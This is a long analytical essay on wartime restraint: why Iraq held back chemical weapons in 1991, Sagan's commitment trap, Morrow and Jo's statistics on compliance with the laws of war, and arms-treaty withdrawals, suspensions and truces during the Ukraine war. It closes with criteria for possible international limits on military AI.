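Suppose Saddam had put the chance of an American nuclear attack at 30% if he used gas and 5% if he didn't. Restraint would then have lowered the risk by 25 percentage points. If he had expected a 30% chance either way, the threat would have given him no reason to hold back, however severe the attack.

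Saddam's beliefs seem to have been between these cases. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), David Palkki, one of the editors of the recordings, argues that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons simply because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Saddam had parts of Baghdad rehearse evacuation and dispersed the Republican Guard, his best troops. But Aziz's remark suggests that at least one adviser thought using chemical weapons would make a nuclear attack more likely, so the nuclear threat probably had some effect.

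The threat to remove the regime has the same weakness. Palkki writes that Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that the United States wanted to overthrow him. Buch and Sagan add that Baker had earlier threatened to remove him merely for staying in Kuwait.

Practical difficulties explain some of the restraint. Coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, unlike many of the Iranians Iraq had gassed, so gas would have been less effective against them. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky, which made it very difficult to use bombers or the crop-spraying planes that Kamel recommended for germ weapons. Kamel told Saddam that the chemical and biological weapons were ready, but Saddam punished people who brought him bad news, so this assurance may not have been reliable. Saddam also wrongly believed that his new chemical weapons were 200 times as destructive as those he had used against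 Iran.

Iraqi artillery batteries had no chemical shells, so unfavourable wind or broken communications can't explain why they didn't fire any. FAS's *Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons* reports that the coalition found none in the ammunition it captured in the Kuwait area, and that senior Iraqi prisoners agreed their divisions had not received any. A former artillery officer told the weapons investigators that the Republican Guard had not used its special system for distributing chemical ammunition before the war. Saddam or his senior commanders had therefore kept gas away from the front before coalition bombing could disrupt its delivery.

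FAS thinks Iraq most likely held back its chemical weapons because it feared retaliation. The recordings suggest, and Golov agrees, that Saddam was mainly saving them in case Israel or the United States used nuclear weapons, or the coalition tried to destroy his government. Neither happened. Bush limited the war to freeing Kuwait and stopped it after four days of ground fighting. On this view, American restraint did as much as American threats to prevent chemical warfare.

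This is the best explanation, but it doesn't easily fit the ground war. On 24 February, as coalition troops entered southern Iraq, Saddam was talking about fighting house to house, so he seems to have thought they might go much further. He still did not use gas. Perhaps he wanted to wait until Baghdad was in danger, or perhaps he no longer had a good way to deliver the gas.

Saddam may also have believed that his chemical and biological weapons had stopped the coalition from going on to Baghdad. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that he did. But Woods and colleagues found no recording in which he said that fear of such attacks on Israel or the United States had stopped the coalition. He credited Iraq's tanks, its fighting spirit and a successful conventional missile strike. The Survey Group relied heavily on prisoners' accounts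 of what Saddam thought, so the recordings are better evidence, although he may have said different things to different people.

### Nerve agent against the rebels

Within days of the ceasefire, all but two of Iraq's provinces were in revolt. Participants told the Survey Group that Kamel ordered the chemical weapons staff to prepare an attack on Shia rebels in the south. He first asked for the nerve agent VX, but none was available, although American intelligence had estimated that Iraq had 10 to 20 tons of it. The staff ruled out mustard gas because it lasts a long time on the ground and the coalition might have detected it, so they chose sarin.

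Around 7 March, technicians mixed the sarin inside bombs at Tamuz airbase, and helicopters flew dozens of missions against rebels around Karbala. One senior participant estimated that they dropped 10 to 20 sarin bombs, while other reports put the number as high as 32. The attack failed, probably because the bombs were designed for fast aircraft at high altitude and did not work properly when helicopters dropped them. Over the next two weeks, the helicopters dropped more than 200 large tear gas bombs instead.

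The main witnesses are more credible than the many detainees who denied everything, because they were describing their own part in a crime. Their account also shows that Iraq could still fill and load chemical bombs after six weeks of air attack, so the bombing had not made chemical warfare impossible. Coalition troops were still in Iraq, and fear of discovery influenced which gas the Iraqis chose but did not stop them from using it.

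Saddam's government was in serious danger by then, so the attack on the rebels fits the explanation that Iraq reserved chemical weapons for emergencies. But it fits fear of retaliation just as well, because the rebels had no gas and nobody had promised to retaliate on their behalf.

### Sagan's commitment trap

After the war, American officials treated the Gulf War as proof that vague nuclear threats work. Baker called the approach "calculated ambiguity", and it became the standing American policy towards countries with chemical or biological weapons. Sagan argues that even a successful threat of this kind is dangerous, because it may force a president to carry it out.

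An enemy judging an American threat can estimate some things in advance, such as how much the United States cares about the dispute and what a nuclear attack would cost it. A threat changes none of these. What it changes is the damage to the president's reputation if he does nothing. It therefore deters by making a nuclear response more likely, and if it fails, the president may feel he has to order an attack that he would otherwise have rejected. Sagan calls this the commitment trap. The risk of nuclear use is

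chance of a chemical attack × chance of a nuclear response to it

Suppose that without a threat there is a 20% chance of a chemical attack and a 1% chance that the president would answer it with nuclear weapons. The overall risk of nuclear use is then 0.2%. If a threat halves the chance of attack but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 30%, the overall risk becomes 3%, 15 times as high. To avoid increasing the risk, the threat would have to cut the chance of attack to below 0.7%. These numbers are invented, and Sagan gives none.

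His main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he discovered them there in October, he told his advisers that his earlier statements made it riskier to do nothing. His warning committed him to act but not to any particular action, and he chose a naval blockade, the mildest military action under discussion.

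Supporters of nuclear threats reply that the United States has given up its own chemical and biological weapons, so it has no other threat strong enough to deter a chemical or biological attack. They also deny that American policy encourages other countries to build nuclear weapons, arguing that those countries care mainly about their neighbours. Sagan finds it odd to claim that a few American words could sway a dictator during a war but have no influence on any country's nuclear plans.

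Critics on the other side say that nobody would believe such a threat, and that the existence of American nuclear weapons is enough to make an enemy cautious. Sagan replies that if nobody would believe the threat when it was spoken, it could not frighten an enemy when left unspoken. But the November recording gives these critics some support, because Aziz feared a nuclear attack before Bush had sent his letter.

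The Gulf War also fits poorly with Sagan's argument that threats can trap the leaders who make them. Bush publicly promised a "terrible price" for three acts. Iraq committed two of them, but Bush still ended the war with Saddam in power. Sagan could answer that burning oil wells is a much smaller provocation than gassing thousands of American soldiers, and that Bush had kept his threats vague to leave himself a choice. Future presidents may have less choice, because Sagan expects them to make more explicit threats so that their enemies will believe them, now that the memoirs have revealed Bush's bluff.

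Sagan would replace the nuclear threat with a firm promise of "prompt and devastating conventional retaliation". This would avoid the pressure to carry out a nuclear threat, but the Gulf War offers little evidence that it would deter better. The clearest conventional threat was Baker's promise to remove the regime, but Saddam already believed that the Americans wanted to overthrow him whatever he did.

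## Statistical studies of compliance with the laws of war

The explanation of Iraq's restraint in 1991 depends heavily on how historians read one leader's remarks. Some political scientists instead score how each side behaved in every war of a period and look for patterns. This lets them check whether an explanation that fits one war also fits the rest, though it tells them little about motives.

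### How Morrow and Jo scored conduct

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) introduced the main data set, which covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each record describes how one side treated one enemy on one of nine issues. For example, French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one record, and German treatment of French prisoners is another. States that fought under a single command count as one side. Belanger (2014) reuses the data in a draft paper, *Fear, Hope, and War*, and counts 222 pairings of a side with an enemy in 48 wars.

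For each record, the researchers searched histories and news reports and rated the severity and frequency of violations, each from 1 to 4. They multiplied the two ratings to get a score from 1, for no violations, to 16. They also rated how far the authorities were responsible, how clearly the acts broke the law and how good the evidence was.

Iraq's use of gas against Iran received 4 for seriousness and 4 for frequency, giving a combined score of 16, the worst possible. This score covers both the badly aimed bombs of the early years and the planned attacks of 1988. Iran's conduct towards Iraq has a separate record. Morrow's draft chapters for the IILJ seminar date Iraq's first violation to 21 October 1983, although Belanger and the CIA both put its first mustard gas attacks in August.

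When a side's conduct changed during a war, the researchers scored its most common behaviour. France broke the gas rules only in small ways at first, but its score reflects its heavier use of gas from the battle of Verdun in 1916 onward.

Morrow then sorted the scores into four grades. He excluded declarations of war, a rule each side can break only once, which left 947 records with some evidence. In 41% of these, the side committed no known violation, and in 32% it committed only minor or infrequent ones. In 21% serious violations were common, and in 6% the side ignored the rule altogether.

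### Which rules armies kept

The table lists the rules in Morrow's order, from best kept to worst kept. He adjusted the ranking for other differences between the wars, so it doesn't match the raw averages exactly. The last column adds the two enemies' grades, so 2 means both kept the rule fully and 8 means both ignored it.

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with any violation | Average combined grade |
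|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and germ weapons | 102 | 23% | 2.49 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 62% | 3.29 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 76% | 3.56 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 75% | 3.39 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 97% | 4.18 |
| Wounded | 59 | 97% | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 93% | 4.64 |
| Civilians | 90 | 98% | 5.09 |

As Morrow expected, armies complied more with rules on weapons that commanders control than with rules that any soldier can break. This pattern also fits other explanations, because gas was the weapon whose military value commanders doubted most.

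The scoring rules also produce part of the ranking. Where specialist histories mentioned no use of gas, the researchers recorded full compliance, and they assumed that any state could have made gas. Where they found nothing about prisoners or civilians, they assumed a few serious violations, because even the best armies commit some. Morrow dropped the pairs in which both sides' scores were only assumed, but he kept the gas records. Many of the 79 pairs with a clean record on gas probably never had gas or a reason to use it, so their restraint is little evidence of the rule's effect.

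### The effect of ratification

Sides committed no violations in 42% of the records where both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, only slightly more than the 39% in the other records. Because issues and wars also differ in many other ways, Morrow estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

He found that when both enemies had ratified a treaty, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. The response to serious violations was about 25% to 160% stronger than in other cases, depending on the type of government and on who had ratified. Full compliance was also somewhat more common. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified.

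Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to keep it, while ratification alone did not change the behaviour of other states. In the draft chapters, democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all. Bombing accounts for about a third of that gap, because no treaty on bombing ever came into force and democracies carried out most of the big bombing campaigns.

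Bombing also distorts one of Morrow's simpler comparisons. On the four issues that officers largely control (gas, armistices, conduct at sea and bombing), both sides kept the rules fully in 57% of pairs that had both ratified, compared with 37% of pairs in which neither had. The second group includes all 80 bombing pairs, and only 20 of those kept the rules fully. Without the bombing pairs, 24 of the remaining 39 did so, or 62%, slightly more than among pairs that had both ratified. The case for ratification is stronger on the other four issues, where the average combined grade was 4.40 if both had ratified and 5.09 if neither had.

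Even if states that ratified a treaty complied clearly more often than the rest, this would not prove that the treaty changed anyone's behaviour, because states tend to ratify rules they already mean to keep. Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 50 of 100 states would keep a rule and the other 50 would break it. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second ratify the treaty, 80% of the states that ratified will keep the rule, against 20% of the rest, although the treaty has changed nothing.

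Morrow largely accepts this, since his theory treats ratification as a signal of what a state intends. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book that grew out of the draft, Chilton concludes that if signatures are useful because they reveal intentions, pressing reluctant governments to sign makes signatures less informative.

### Retaliation and timing

Enemies usually complied to a similar degree. In Morrow's comparison, the two sides received the same compliance grade in 54% of cases, compared with about 33% expected by chance, and were more than one grade apart in only 7%. But he stresses that the pattern is looser than tit for tat. When one side went from full compliance to ignoring a rule, its enemy's conduct typically worsened by about one grade.

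A simple comparison may still overstate retaliation if each side breaks a rule because the other did. Morrow therefore replaced the enemy's actual conduct with conduct predicted from other facts about the war, and the pattern remained. But each record sums up a whole war, so the data don't show the order of events.

He found little sign that enemies retaliated on one issue for violations on another. Of 28 possible links between issues, five passed a loose statistical test, and about three would have passed by chance. In the Second World War, for example, the limits on bombing and submarines collapsed but the ban on gas did not.

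Violations came early. By Morrow's estimate, a side had about a 15% chance of committing its first violation of a rule within a month, just over 30% within six months and just over 50% within two years. Once the enemy had broken a rule, a side had about a five in six chance of breaking it too within five days. Morrow had predicted that a state with something to gain from a violation would commit it at once. In 11 of 17 early violations that his statistics did not predict, he judged that the violator would have come out ahead even if the victim retaliated. Italy's bombing of Ethiopia and Japan's use of gas in China are among them.

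The risk of violation may also fall over time because governments that never intended to keep a rule break it in the first weeks, leaving only the more restrained ones. This could happen even if no government's temptation to break the rule changed. Quick responses are also hard to interpret, because if two armies both abused prisoners from the first battle, one would appear to be retaliating against the other.

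Morrow found nine cases in which a side seriously broke a rule that had lasted at least a year. None of the nine violators was clearly winning, and only one, Serbia in 1915, was clearly losing. This fits neither Morrow's model, which predicted that the winning side would commit such violations, nor the common view that the losing side does. In the Serbian case, the army marched some 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains as winter approached, and many died.

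All these estimates depend heavily on the World Wars, which supply 41% of Belanger's pairings and 52 of the 77 worst scores. Belanger found that keeping the rules probably helps a state win, but without the World Wars, the effect of a side's own compliance was no longer statistically significant. It could also be that losing leads states to break the rules, since Morrow found that losing sides behaved worse.

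### The killing of civilians

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco counted the civilians that states deliberately killed in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva conventions killed fewer, even when those states were democracies or both sides had joined the conventions. States killed more in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when they fought for expansive aims. The results held when the researchers left out the World Wars.

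This conflicts with Morrow's findings less than it seems to. Civilians were the worst-protected group in his data and can seldom retaliate, so he would expect treaties to help them least. The measures also differ, since a grade of 1 to 4 can show whether a side ignored a rule but can't distinguish ten thousand deaths from a million.

Downes disagrees with both in *Targeting Civilians in War*. He argues that states target civilians when the war is going badly, or when they want to annex land and see its people as a threat, and that democracies are especially likely to do so when desperate. His claim about desperation can be reconciled with Morrow's finding that violations come early, because Morrow's analysis of timing covers only the first violation. A state that bombs a few houses in the first month may bomb whole cities in the third year. The disagreement about democracies is harder to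 settle. Valentino and colleagues found no effect of the type of government. They think their results differ from Downes's earlier work partly because he recorded only whether a state targeted civilians, while they counted the dead.

Outside pressure may explain why the same treaty works in some wars and not others. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of the same period, found that states bound by the conventions were more likely to spare civilians if they had relatively strong democratic allies, trading partners or fellow members of international organisations. Such partners can offer benefits or threaten to withdraw them. Iraq's Western partners could have pressed it to stop using gas in the 1980s, but they were more worried about an Iranian victory.

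### Soldiers, voters and the chemical taboo

Surveys test more directly whether people think a weapon is wrong in itself. In 1944 the US Army surveyed a representative sample of its enlisted men in Hawaii, and *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses the declassified answers. Some 24% favoured using gas against Japan first, and another 67% favoured using it in retaliation. Few of these soldiers can have thought gas was always unacceptable, so any American taboo in the Pacific was stronger among leaders than in the ranks. Soldiers exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

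People may also hide their views. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* used three list experiments to get round this. In a list experiment, researchers show one group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a statement supporting the use of chemical weapons. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% must support using the weapons, though no individual has admitted it. The experiments found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misreport their views when asked directly.

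Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a war, and asking the questions may change opinions. *Breaking Bad* found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes made them less accurate about their country's legal duties, and that telling them about earlier survey results could increase support for such crimes. War does not always change opinion, though. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian views on using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

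### Recent surveys of wars

Morrow and Jo's data stop in 1991 and leave out civil wars. Newer surveys cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Geneva Academy's *IHL in Focus Annual Report* examined 22 conflicts between July 2023 and June 2024 for breaches of international humanitarian law, the modern name for the laws of war. A later survey, War Watch, covered 23 conflicts from July 2024 to the end of 2025. Irish Examiner's *International law meant to limit effects of war at breaking point* quotes War Watch's lead author, Stuart Casey-Maslen, as saying that atrocities recur "because past ones were tolerated". The survey puts civilian deaths at well over 100,000 in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Arab News' *International law at ‘breaking point’ amid ‘epidemic’ of conflicts*.

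These surveys document violations in much more detail than a score of 1 to 16 does, but they can't measure what the treaties prevented. Chilton notes that 196 countries have signed the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so there are almost no non-signatories to compare them with.

### Gas in the statistics and in the archives

Both the statistics and the archives show that gas use was usually one-sided. Of Morrow's 23 pairs of enemies with a violation, only 9 had violations by both sides. The archives also support his point about central control. Japan could recall its gas shells from the Pacific front in 1944, and Iraq could keep its shells away from Kuwait in 1991, but no government could take away its soldiers' ability to shoot prisoners.

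Ratification explains the gas cases poorly. Italy and Iraq used gas against fellow parties to the Geneva Protocol, while Japan and the United States largely refrained from using it in the Pacific, although neither had ratified the protocol. The opponent's ability to retaliate fits these cases much better.

Morrow found that the balance of power had little effect on compliance, but he measured power by population, steel, energy use, military spending and troop numbers, adjusted for distance. By these measures Iran was a serious opponent for Iraq, but it lacked gas in 1983, and the data set does not measure gas stocks or masks.

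Archival evidence also contradicts the finding that retaliation is swift. After the German attack at Ypres in April 1915, the British took five months to retaliate with gas at Loos, because they first had to build the means. In the Second World War, armies sometimes chose not to respond, as Germany did after the Jasło incident and the reported Soviet attacks of 1941. Data on violations leave out most incidents of this kind because they did not escalate into gas warfare.

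## Treaty notices and inspections: arms limits during the war in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine began in 2014 and became a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Government archives on the war are closed, but a state that leaves an arms treaty must notify the other members in writing, and laboratories report what they find in samples from the battlefield. The notices are reliable about dates and legal arguments, though governments choose which reasons to give. Laboratories can identify a chemical but usually not the army that used it.

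### Landmines: the neighbours that left

The 1997 mine ban treaty, signed in Ottawa, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol did on gas. Its text, published by UNMAS as the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, commits members "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Members have four years to destroy their stocks. The treaty allows no reservations, so a member can't promise to obey only while its enemy does. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

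By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russia, China and the United States never joined.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states filed their withdrawal notices on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026 and left the treaty with 162 members. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines.

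None of the five was at war, but under the treaty's exit rule, waiting until they were would have been too late. If a government puts the chance of war at 1% a month, it has a 0.99^6, or 94%, chance of staying at peace for the six months its withdrawal needs to take effect. If it waits until the danger is 10% a month, the chance falls to 0.9^6, or 53%. The rule stops a state from dropping the ban during a war, when the ban matters most, but it also gives a worried state a reason to leave early. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1936 instead let a country at war suspend its obligations, but Japan still left that system in peacetime.

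The exit rule can't be the whole explanation, because armies also need time to make mines and train with them. A border with Russia doesn't determine whether a country leaves either, since Norway has one, though it is short and remote, and stayed in the treaty.

### Ukraine's suspension

Because Ukraine was already at war, withdrawing from the mine ban would have had no effect until the fighting ended. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but the following month parliament voted, with 299 members in favour, to suspend the ban until Russia's aggression stops completely (Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). The treaty doesn't mention suspension. The United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025) reproduces Ukraine's one-sentence notice, which cites the Vienna Convention of 1969, the treaty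 that governs other treaties. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) calls Ukraine the first state to refuse its obligations under the mine ban during an armed conflict.

The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that states that join a treaty covering all conflicts must have foreseen some kind of war. That is persuasive, since a ban on a weapon would have little purpose if states could suspend it in wartime.

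The group also argues that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances doesn't cover the outbreak of hostilities. If that's right, Ukraine couldn't rely on the rule as it did, but this alone wouldn't forbid a suspension. The legal commentary the group quotes even says that states have historically treated the outbreak of war as a change of circumstances.

The other members sided against Ukraine. At their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among those that had filed formal objections. By August 2026 Ukraine had not sent a notice of withdrawal.

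Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* describes Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling as the most serious violations in the treaty's history, but adds that Russia uses mines "on a far greater scale". The violations began before the suspension. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, when the treaty plainly forbade Ukraine to acquire them. The case fits Morrow's finding that compliance is worst when only one of two enemies has ratified a treaty, since Ukraine gave up its mines without a promise from Russia in return.

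### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, and those that fail to explode remain dangerous for years, much like mines. A 2008 convention bans them on similar terms, including the rule against leaving during a war. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and left in March 2025, the first country to do so. It is not known to have owned any, so it left to be free to acquire them.

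Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023, when ordinary artillery shells were running short. No member of the convention broke a promise in these transfers, but the transfers gave Lithuania an example of a friendly army that found the weapon useful. In August 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) noted new threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation.

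### Tear gas and chloropicrin

Japan's generals argued in 1946 that their "special smoke" fell outside the treaties. The Geneva Protocol left room for disagreement about tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members, which include Russia and Ukraine, to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". Police may still use them, so every member can lawfully keep tear gas. For this one kind of gas, the convention limits only use, as the Protocol did.

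Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping tear-gas grenades from drones into trenches and dugouts to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them. Japanese infantry used special smoke in much the same way. Ukraine had counted about 9,000 chemical attacks by mid-2025 but attributed only three deaths directly to them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, sent experts at Ukraine's request. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, it found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and other samples from the front. Ukrainians had collected the samples, and the experts checked the records of who had handled them. The OPCW did not say who had used the gas, because its mission was to give technical help, not to assign blame. The UN specialists who went to Iran in 1984 worked under a similar restriction.

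The accusation about chloropicrin is more serious, because using it in battle would be illegal under any reading of the convention. It was a choking agent in the First World War and is now mainly a farm chemical. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it, and Dutch and German intelligence services did the same in July 2025. The OPCW did not identify it in any of its three reports. That is weak evidence against the accusation, since chloropicrin evaporates easily, but the public case rests on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

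Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. It expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027 to examine its claims, according to Fenin (2026), *Следствие везли*, in the pro-government newspaper Izvestia. Neither side argues that tear gas is lawful in battle. The convention has therefore changed what governments say about tear gas, even if it hasn't stopped troops from using it.

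The penalties have been modest. The United States, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian military units and officials. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Ukraine went further in December 2024, when its security service charged General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's chemical defence troops, with ordering chemical attacks. A bomb killed him in Moscow the next day, and Ukrainian officials told reporters that the service had planted it.

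### Truces made during the war

Some limits began only after the invasion. Under the Black Sea grain deal of 22 July 2022, which Turkey and the United Nations arranged, Russia let ships carry food out of three Ukrainian ports. Inspectors from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the United Nations checked the ships near Istanbul, partly to make sure that none brought in weapons. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing. Russia suspended its participation for a few days that autumn after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol, then rejoined.

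The deal lasted 360 days and moved almost 33 million tonnes of food. In July 2023 Russia refused to renew it, complaining that sanctions still hindered its own food and fertiliser exports. Ukraine then opened a route along its coast, after its missiles and sea drones pushed Russian warships back. Ukraine's growing ability to hit Russian ships protected this trade better than the expired agreement could.

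Promises to spare power stations have done much worse. In March 2025, after a call with President Donald Trump, President Vladimir Putin agreed to stop attacking energy sites for 30 days. Ukraine accepted a week later. Each side accused the other of dozens of violations, and the Kremlin let the pause lapse in April.

A second pause, in late January 2026, was to last one week. Pavel Baev noted in PRIO's *'Energy truce' could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* that it matched Russia's usual routine of five or six quieter days after each massive strike. Russia was therefore giving up little by agreeing to it. On 2 February, hours after Trump spoke of Putin's promise, Russia launched its largest barrage of the year so far, according to FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026).

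Trump announced another "energy ceasefire" on 11 October 2026. Meduza's *Trump again says Russia and Ukraine agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials in Kyiv had no information about it. Two days later the Kremlin reported no new progress and repeated that it wanted a lasting peace, not a truce. *Russia's Answer to Trump's Energy Ceasefire?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, counted 76 Russian attacks on the power grid in a week.

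By then both countries could damage each other's energy supplies, which repeated-game theory suggests should have made restraint easier. But they had no agreed list of protected sites and no neutral observer, and in October they didn't agree that a truce existed. Atalan (2026), in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?*, argues that a pause can hold only with a narrow register of targets, independent satellite checks and graduated responses to violations. Schelling's clear lines and the forgiving strategies of game theory support much the same design.

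A narrower, local truce was in effect on 5 December 2026 to let engineers make repairs for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Strikes had cut the plant off from its external power line, leaving it dependent on emergency diesel generators (Hyatt (2026), in *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*). The truce covered only this site and these repairs, and a nuclear accident there would endanger both sides.

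Prisoner exchanges have lasted longest. The swap of 26 June 2026, with 160 men from each side, was the 76th since 2022, according to Xinhua's *Russia, Ukraine swap 160 prisoners of war each* (2026). The United Arab Emirates helped arrange it. The swaps vary widely in size. In May 2025 the two countries agreed to exchange 1,000 prisoners each, while a swap in August 2026 freed only ten on each side, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Release 20 Prisoners of War* (2026).

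These exchanges are almost self-enforcing. Both sides hand over their prisoners at about the same time, so a side that cheats gets back at most one batch of its men for nothing and loses the chance to recover the next. The exchanges do little for men still in captivity. United Nations monitors have documented widespread torture of Ukrainian prisoners in Russia. They have also documented abuse of Russian prisoners, mostly soon after capture.

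### Who dropped which limit

The war also damaged New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

| Limit | Who set it aside | At war? | How |
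|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | No | Lawful withdrawal |
| Mine ban | Ukraine | Yes | Suspension that other members reject |
| Cluster munitions ban | Lithuania | No | Lawful withdrawal |
| Chemical weapons ban | Russia, according to Ukraine and its allies | Yes | Alleged use, which Russia denies |
| Grain deal | Russia | Yes | Refusal to renew |
| New START | Russia | Yes, but not with the United States | Suspension, then expiry |

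Neighbouring countries followed the rules for leaving the weapons bans, while Ukraine and Russia stayed in them and, by most accounts, broke them. Ukraine could not lawfully leave the mine ban. Russia could have left the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that would have looked like an admission that it had broken the treaty.

The neighbours faced few consequences for leaving because their withdrawals were lawful. The December 2025 meeting expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered too weak. That same week the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a looser US policy on mines.

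None of the neighbours left the chemical weapons ban, although they accuse Russia of breaking it. One reason may be that mines can slow an invading army along a land border, while few officers expect the same of gas. Another may be that Russia belongs to the chemical ban but not to the others, so only the chemical ban restricts both sides on paper. The notices don't show which explanation is right, but Norway's choice shows that Russia's absence from a treaty doesn't force a neighbour to leave it.

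The mine ban was vulnerable to fear of war because it limits possession as well as use. A country that expects an invasion in three years has to start making mines now. Under a ban on use alone, like the Geneva Protocol, Finland and Poland could have stockpiled mines and still complied until fighting began.

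## Analogies, simulations and early cases: limits on AI under conflict pressure

No war has yet tested a restraint agreement on AI. Evidence on how one would fare comes from comparisons with older weapons, from games in which AI models play national leaders, and from the first disputes over what armed forces may do with AI.

### Criteria drawn from past weapons limits

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to limit weapons from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions. Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work. States want it when a weapon's perceived horror (the suffering, civilian deaths or instability it causes) outweighs its military value. Whether they can make it work depends on four things:

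- the rule draws a clear line;
- armies can follow it in real fighting;
- each side can check what the others are doing;
- only a few countries have to agree.

In this account, military value matters most, which is why states have kept nuclear weapons but mostly given up gas, although nuclear weapons are more horrible. The legal status of an agreement matters little, because fear of retaliation is what restrains armies in war.

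Most of this agrees with the evidence from the world wars, though some of the examples are too neat. Scharre and Lamberth attributed Hitler's early restraint towards British cities to fear of retaliation, but the Luftwaffe also had better uses for its bombers. They counted the landmine ban as largely successful, but five of Russia's neighbours have since left it. The ban was total and clear, so these withdrawals suggest that a clear line does not protect a limit once a weapon looks useful enough.

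The paper appeared shortly before ChatGPT made language models famous, and it still expressed doubt that very large training runs were worth their cost.

### Three possible limits on AI

The criteria give quite different results for a cap on the computing used to train a model, a ban on autonomous attacks without human approval, and a rule keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The answers in the table are judgements based on the older cases, not measurements.

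| Question | Cap on training compute | Human approval for attacks | No AI in nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a violation be visible? | Partly | Hardly ever | No |
| Can the victim retaliate in kind? | Yes, if it has enough chips | Yes, if it has similar weapons | Yes, but it would gain little |
| How large is the military gain? | Uncertain, perhaps very large | Large where radio links fail | Small for most nuclear states |
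| Can a state break the rule in secret? | With difficulty | Easily, by changing software | Easily |
| Does a false alarm about a violation matter? | Yes, but there is time to check | Yes, and there is little time | Less than a false warning of attack |

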